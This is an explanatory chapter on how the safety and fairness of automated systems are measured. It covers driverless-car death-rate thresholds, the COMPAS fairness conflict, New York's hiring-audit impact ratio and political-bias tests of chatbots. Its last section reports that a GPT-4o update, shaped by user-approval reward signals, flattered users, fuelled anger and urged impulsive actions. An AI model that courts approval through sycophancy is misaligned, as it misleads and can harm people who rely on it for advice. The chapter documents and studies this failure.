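Even a perfectly measured crash rate can't be used to approve a car without a threshold. The average human driver is a natural standard, but that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol impairment is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes would lower the human baseline to roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles.

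Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a far stricter standard. They think society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines, and propose a death rate 1,000 times lower than the human one. The choice of standard also determines how much evidence a company needs:

| Standard | Highest acceptable death rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
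| Average without alcohol-related crashes (rough estimate) | 0.64 | 466 million |
| 1,000 times safer than average | 0.00109 | 275 billion |

Waymo reported over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, driving 275 billion miles would take more than 1,300 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate a lower figure, about 30 billion miles, because they assume a higher human death rate and don't require 95% confidence. They favour relying on a formal model partly because they consider such a test impossible.

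Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. If the cars really are safer, delaying them means human drivers will cause crashes that the cars would have avoided. Streetsblog USA welcomes the IIHS results but calls the human standard "way too low".

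Smart Cities Dive quotes Adkins as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video". That is a good argument against judging a fleet by one crash, but it is weaker in the school bus case, where the same violation happened repeatedly, including after a repair. An average can also improve while one group, such as children crossing to a bus, faces more risk. A regulator could therefore require both a low crash rate and compliance with specific rules.

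Test-driving cannot show before release that the death rate is low, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. This approach depends on companies sharing mileage and crash data, and on regulators checking whether a repair has worked.

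## Risk scores and hiring: fairness definitions that conflict

People disagree about what fairness is, whereas they agree about what a car crash is, even if they disagree about how many are acceptable. Two people who both want a fair algorithm may want different numbers to be equal across groups. A dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, led researchers to prove that some of these numbers usually cannot all be equalized at the same time.

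### Two readings of the same table

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, and judges in several parts of the US used it. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software gave each a score from 1 to 10. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with records of new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. People with these scores appear as "flagged" in the table.

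| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica focused on the defendants who did not reoffend. COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants in this group (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). These shares are the false positive rates. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS failed to flag, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

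Northpointe focused on the defendants COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended. This share is the predictive value. Northpointe's standard, which Chouldechova (2017) calls predictive parity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires the predictive value to be the same for every group. COMPAS roughly met this standard, so a flag indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

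Both calculations are correct. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged black defendants by all black defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe's measure divides the same number by all black defendants who were flagged. ProPublica replied that Northpointe's measure suits the judges who use the score, but that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals see the matter very differently.

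### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova shows that the gap in false positive rates follows from predictive parity and a difference in base rates. In ProPublica's data, the base rate, or the share of a group that reoffends, was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

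FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose the predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.35 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 (50%) | 360 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 390 | 234 |
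| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 260 of 600 (43%) | 156 of 840 (19%) |

A developer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 208 people in group B, which would help nobody. It would also reduce the predictive value of a flag in group B to 39%, giving judges a reason to take those flags less seriously. Raising the cutoff for group A would be more sensible, but the score would then miss more of that group's reoffenders.

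Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: as with a calibrated forecast, a score of 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending, whichever group the person belongs to.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
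- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or

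*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rate *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If *p* is the same, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but that score would be useless to a judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these exceptions. The result applies equally to human judges who estimate risk. A better algorithm can reduce errors, but it cannot remove the conflict while prediction is imperfect and base rates differ.

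Anyone with the data can compute each definition exactly, but they can't determine by computation which one is right. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend none of them, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Arrests stand in for offences

Every figure above depends on what counts as reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* counted new arrests within two years, including those for misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, but left out traffic tickets. This measure misses people who commit crimes without being caught and counts innocent people who are arrested as reoffenders.

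Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 24%. A score trained on these records would rate the first group as riskier, and a calibration check on the same records would not reveal the error. If developers could observe offences directly, the recorded base rates would be equal and a score could meet all three conditions. But arrest records omit undetected crimes, so it is hard to know how much of an actual difference in arrest rates comes from policing.

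Errors in the records are easier to fix. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall reoffending rate in that data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Choosing the label is therefore a judgement, as it was for the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose labels. They mostly worked with whatever data they already had. They weighed validity against simplicity, cost and how easily a model could predict the label, and sometimes replaced a label with one that was easier to predict. So data scientists can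 choose a label for convenience, and a fairness calculation that assumes the label is valid will not reveal this.

### Law, context and the cost of each error

A legislature can choose a fairness definition without proving it correct. Companies then know what they have to meet, though people who prefer another definition may still think the law is unfair. Chouldechova notes that statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may require it, but she finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

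How a score is used can also narrow the choice of fairness definition, because it affects which errors do harm. If a high-risk flag leads to a longer sentence, false positives matter a great deal. Chouldechova shows that the difference in average sentence between two groups of people who would not reoffend is the added sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would imply an average of about 2.6 extra months for black defendants who would not reoffend. But US federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. A flag there may bring help, so people wrongly rated as low risk lose out.

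Another approach is to weight each error by the harm it does. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. If the ratio is *k*, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to flag anyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That cutoff is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15, so the choice of estimate would change the decision for many defendants. This policy applies one cutoff to everyone, which generally leaves the false positive rates unequal when base rates differ. Someone who objects to the inequality could count it as a harm too, but would have to decide how much weight to give it.

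Learning from people's preferences would not avoid the choice either. If a developer asked people which decisions seemed fair, judges might favour flags that indicate the same risk in every group, while defendants might care more about their chance of being wrongly flagged. The reward model's compromise between these views would then depend on whom the developer asked.

### New York's impact ratio

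New York City has written a fairness metric into law for hiring. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city department that enforces the law, defines the central number:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

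If a tool advances 30 of 60 men and 16 of 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that auditors can calculate the ratio without true labels. This is useful because employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. But the ratio does not measure how accurately a tool judges qualifications. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants.

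Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but leaves the smallest groups unprotected.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

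The ratio also measures only who advances. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that bias includes both unequal access to jobs and other resources and harms such as stereotyping in everyday interactions. A language model could write more dismissive summaries of women's applications and still have a ratio of 1 if it advanced men and women at the same rate.

With a language model, an auditor can also submit the same CV many times and change only the name. A consistent difference in scores would show that the name affected the result. This tests whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants equally, which is another definition of fairness. The test would miss a penalty for career breaks, even if it fell mostly on women.

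### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and the required notices for 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

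Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer whose tool has a low ratio may prefer to risk the fine, so tools with published audits probably have higher ratios on average than hiring tools in general.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The paper also reports that 96% of the individual ratios in the *Null Compliance* study were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain many ratios (DCWP's first example has 23).

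Missing data makes even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each ratio by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose the example with 40 women also included 20 applicants who had not given their sex. The women's ratio would be 0.53 if all 20 were women whom the tool had rejected, and 1.2 if all were women whom it had selected.

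On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so that audit's results provide no information about the hiring tool.

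The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

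DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones, but an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws would determine whether the tool is unlawful.

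## Political questions: tests of even-handedness

Developers test even-handedness on political questions by measuring a property of a model's answers, such as whether it helps both sides of a dispute equally well. They do this because there is no agreed answer on abortion or gun control to compare a chatbot's answer with, and nothing to count in the way that an auditor can count how many men and women a hiring tool selected.

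### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test that uses pairs of prompts to make the same request from opposing sides. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of requiring voters to show photo ID, and the other for an essay against it. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics in US politics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and summaries of research.

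Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are similarly helpful. For essays, the grader compares their evidence and persuasiveness.
- Opposing perspectives is how far each answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines the request.

The main measure in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* is even-handedness, for which a grader compares two answers and can choose the first, the second or "similarly helpful". A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about 50%, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. It tested its own models with a system prompt (standing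 instructions) telling them to be even-handed, but it tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

The score does not show which side a model favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, failing about 81 pairs, and would have got the same score whether it had helped the left more in all of those pairs or helped each side more in half of them.

A model could also score 100% by writing two equally poor essays, which is one reason to have the other measures. One of these is opposing perspectives, but it is unclear what a good score on it would be. The grader rates hedging from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find, and the score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%. Anthropic treats a high score as a sign that the model considers counterarguments, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay might prefer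 an answer rated 1.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had presented a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

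GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Like a medical rubric, its instructions list what to look for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes,
- amplifying the political slant of the question,
- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side more fully than others, unless the user asked for one side, and
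- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The older models with the worst scores were o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having a larger effect than charged conservative ones. It also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage doesn't show how often answers to political questions are biased, because it is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and homework.

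Going by the published criteria, the two tests would detect different faults in the pair of essays on voter ID:

| Fault | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| One side gets a detailed essay and the other a few bullet points | Detects it, because one answer is more helpful | Probably misses it, because the grader scores each answer alone and the user asked for one side |
| The model tells both users that it personally agrees with them | Probably misses it, because the answers are equally helpful | Detects a personal political opinion |
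| The model refuses both requests | Detects it as refusals | Detects it as political refusals |
| Both essays contain equally convincing invented statistics | Probably misses it | Probably misses it, because factual error is not one of the five kinds of bias |

### When the sides are unequal, or there are more than two

Treating two sides alike is easiest to defend when they disagree about values. Anthropic's test also includes requests for research that supports a position. If most of the research favours one side, a model that reports it accurately will give more evidence for that side, and the grader may mark the pair of responses as uneven. The grader considers accuracy when it rates explanations, which should reduce this problem, but a model trained on the score could still learn to exaggerate the weaker case or understate the stronger one.

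Researchers call the habit of giving weak and strong claims equal standing "both-sidesism". The political economist Andrew Hall gives an example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the user to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but developers still have to decide which questions are settled.

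Many political systems also have more than two sides. *Polistemics* (2026) tests how accurately and impartially models present the positions of German and Dutch parties, and measures even-handedness as the gap between the best- and worst-treated party. In the basic condition, the German parties' scores ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the model's information was incomplete or contradictory. In one condition, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below those for the other parties. Most of the gaps came from unfaithful or badly calibrated answers, which a test for slanted wording alone would have missed.

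*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses pairs of legally equivalent international disputes that involve different countries, plus control pairs to estimate the baseline difference in a model's answers. One Qwen3.5 model rejected the premise of one dispute but not the other in 22.3% of the main pairs, and another did so in 14.2%. The rate for the remaining models was at most 2.8%. An average refusal rate would hide this asymmetry because it doesn't distinguish refusing one country's scenarios from refusing both.

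### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system could be fully neutral. The moderate position between left and right is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. In practice, training data and human raters add further biases.

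They nevertheless think that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can

- refuse,
- give related information without answering directly,
- present all reasonable views, or
- label its answer as biased.

A whole system can treat all users and political topics alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth approach is to have many AI systems with different political leanings, like a varied press.

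Each approach has a drawback. Refusing avoids a slanted answer but might prevent members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tested models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, while GPT-4o usually gave a direct answer.

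The approaches can also conflict, as definitions of fairness do. A system that mirrors each user's views would do badly on OpenAI's test, which penalises amplifying a user's slant. Anthropic's main measure is closest to treating political topics alike, so a score of 100% on this measure would show that a model had succeeded at one approximation of neutrality, not that it was neutral. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, a developer can still find that one model favours a side more than another does.

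Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. This neutrality would require justifying political principles without assuming that one way of life is better than others.

### How much the grader matters

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of 250 prompts. On even-handedness, it agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on about 92%. Human raters doing a similar task agreed with each other 85% of the time.

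Most pairs passed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models agreed in 92% of cases, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed in about 82% by chance. They therefore achieved only slightly more than half of the possible improvement over chance.

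Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the scores given by Claude and GPT-5 as graders differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely called the issue complex, or when one side got a better argument. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader was.

Graders can also agree because they share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four model judges all rated Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, as more biased than Wikipedia, though they differed widely in how often they called an article neutral.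 Grokipedia may well be more biased, but the judges could also have agreed because they share a preference for Wikipedia's style.

Comparing graders with people is a better check. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared how three models and three people rated the left or right slant of 100 answers. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the people's, so they accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The study deliberately used the setting in which the models agreed least with each other, so their agreement with people may be higher in other settings. The three people were volunteers from the researchers' own lab and may not see slant as the wider public does.

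### The slant that users perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare LLMs' answers on political topics head to head, without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, covering 24 models and 30 topics.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, people's ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

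Hall reports that in a later round in late summer 2025, Grok seemed the most left-leaning of the major models. Yet Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. Westwood and his colleagues asked neutral questions, such as whether the US should abolish the death penalty, and an Alibaba model said yes. A model could give that answer by default and still write equally good essays for both sides on request.

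The disagreement with OpenAI is more direct. OpenAI also asks neutral questions, and its grader found little or no bias in the answers, whereas the public considered OpenAI's models the most slanted. The two studies used different questions and only partly the same models, but Hall says his team's research often finds such differences between the ratings of models and people. He objects to companies using their own models as graders and compares this to students marking their own exams. Anyone can rerun Anthropic's test with another grader, because the company has published its prompts and instructions. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes Llama, though he says this work is unrelated to the research.)

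A weakness of measuring perceived slant is that a correct answer may seem biased to people who dislike it. Hall accepts this and plans to test questions with clear factual answers. The existing study mostly avoids the problem because its topics are questions of values. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers as better, and instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived. But surveys this large are too expensive to repeat regularly, and Hall doesn't think AI can predict their results accurately yet.

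### Equal approval as a different standard

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, agrees that AI systems can't be free of values, but thinks neutrality can still have a measurable definition. The neutral answer is the one that gets the highest approval that both sides can share equally. In practice, researchers first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From those left, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides. Suppose three answers about voter ID got these approval rates:

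| Answer | Supporters of voter ID | Opponents of voter ID |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for voter ID | 80% | 30% |
| Gives both sides' arguments | 65% | 62% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 25% | 25% |

The refusal has no gap, but the standard rules it out because both groups prefer the balanced answer, which gives both sides' arguments. Of the two remaining answers, the balanced one has the smaller gap, 3 points rather than 50. This standard is stricter than requiring only an absence of slant, which a refusal could satisfy.

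In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this standard on 20 US issues. They took questions from Reddit and collected 1,600 AI answers, and 7,434 Americans each rated a random selection. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the standard most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that argued for their own side. Default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals, but Grok's did not. In the earlier survey, Gemini seemed neutral and Grok left-leaning. The results may differ because the models and questions had changed.

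Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests for covering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, leaving terms such as "balance" loosely defined, and not using human evaluations. They also call the methods opaque, which seems unfair in Anthropic's case because it published its test.

Equal approval is a form of learned preference, and Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval, much like a reward model. This standard gives each side equal weight, whereas ordinary preference training merges everyone's ratings, so a larger group can outweigh a smaller one. Someone still has to choose the sides, which Stray admits may be the hardest part. He would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. He also notes that equal treatment can be unjust when one side has much more power.

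Approval doesn't establish truth either, since both sides could approve of a false answer. The 2026 study therefore asked about policies such as a carbon tax, not about whether the climate is changing.

In her thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) objects to giving a single verdict. She compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distributions of people's answers in different countries, which describes the model's values without declaring any of them neutral.

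### What the US government asks suppliers to show

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply them. Under this guidance, "truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan. The guidance doesn't explain what to do if the two conflict, for example when the evidence favours one party's claim.

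Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. None of these has to include a test of political bias. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, and the guidance gives paired political prompts as an example. Like New York's hiring law, the guidance sets no minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

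The neutrality principle also forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Tests of outputs can't establish intent. A model that leans left because of its training data could fail a paired-prompt test even if its developer didn't intend the bias.

The guidance applied to new contracts immediately, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists it as in force from that date. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. It doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Contracts should allow an agency to end a purchase if the supplier refuses to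 correct a violation. However, the guidance requires no test or score, so agencies may disagree about what counts as a violation.

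## Conversation: the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the limits of learned preference

Stray's equal-approval standard makes people's ratings the target for political answers. Developers had already used ratings for years to train chatbots for ordinary conversation, where it is hard to specify a good reply in advance. Someone who asks for help wording an apology wants it to sound sincere and suit the friend who will read it, and no program can check that. But ratings can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered people. The company thinks users' ratings were part of the cause.

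### From choices to a reward

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show raters two answers to the same message and ask which is better. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater liked the name, the caution or the extra detail.

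The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. It would also be 73% if they scored 102 and 101, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes these scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. To build it, they take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

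The developers then train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − τ × drift,

where τ sets how heavily the drift counts. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If the chatbot now always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the drift is ln(100), or about 4.6.

The penalty matters because reward models make mistakes, especially on unusual answers. Suppose the starting model gives a bizarre reply once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above all the normal replies. The best strategy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The chatbot would then give the bizarre reply about 2% of the time with τ = 1, and 99.8% of the time with the weaker penalty of τ = 0.5.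 A stronger penalty protects better against such mistakes, but it also makes it harder for the chatbot to learn rare replies that really are better.

### What changed in the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update changed how training used user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer.

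Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal, based on user feedback, probably made the problem worse because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it does so in general.

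This can happen even if no individual signal gets worse. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points below. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards flattery.

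OpenAI says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company saw this as a possible safety problem because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly identified. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, though some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

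The update had good test results, but the testers' impressions gave OpenAI a reason to hold it back. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

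The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. The test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to win users' approval would probably do well. A more independent test could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the model praised the plan more when it was the user's, that would be evidence of sycophancy, even if the developer didn't know how good the plan was. Like the paired prompts for political bias, this test would measure one part of a vague concept operationally.

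OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction better matches what users want from advice but, like patients' outcomes, it is slow to measure and depends on many things besides the advice.

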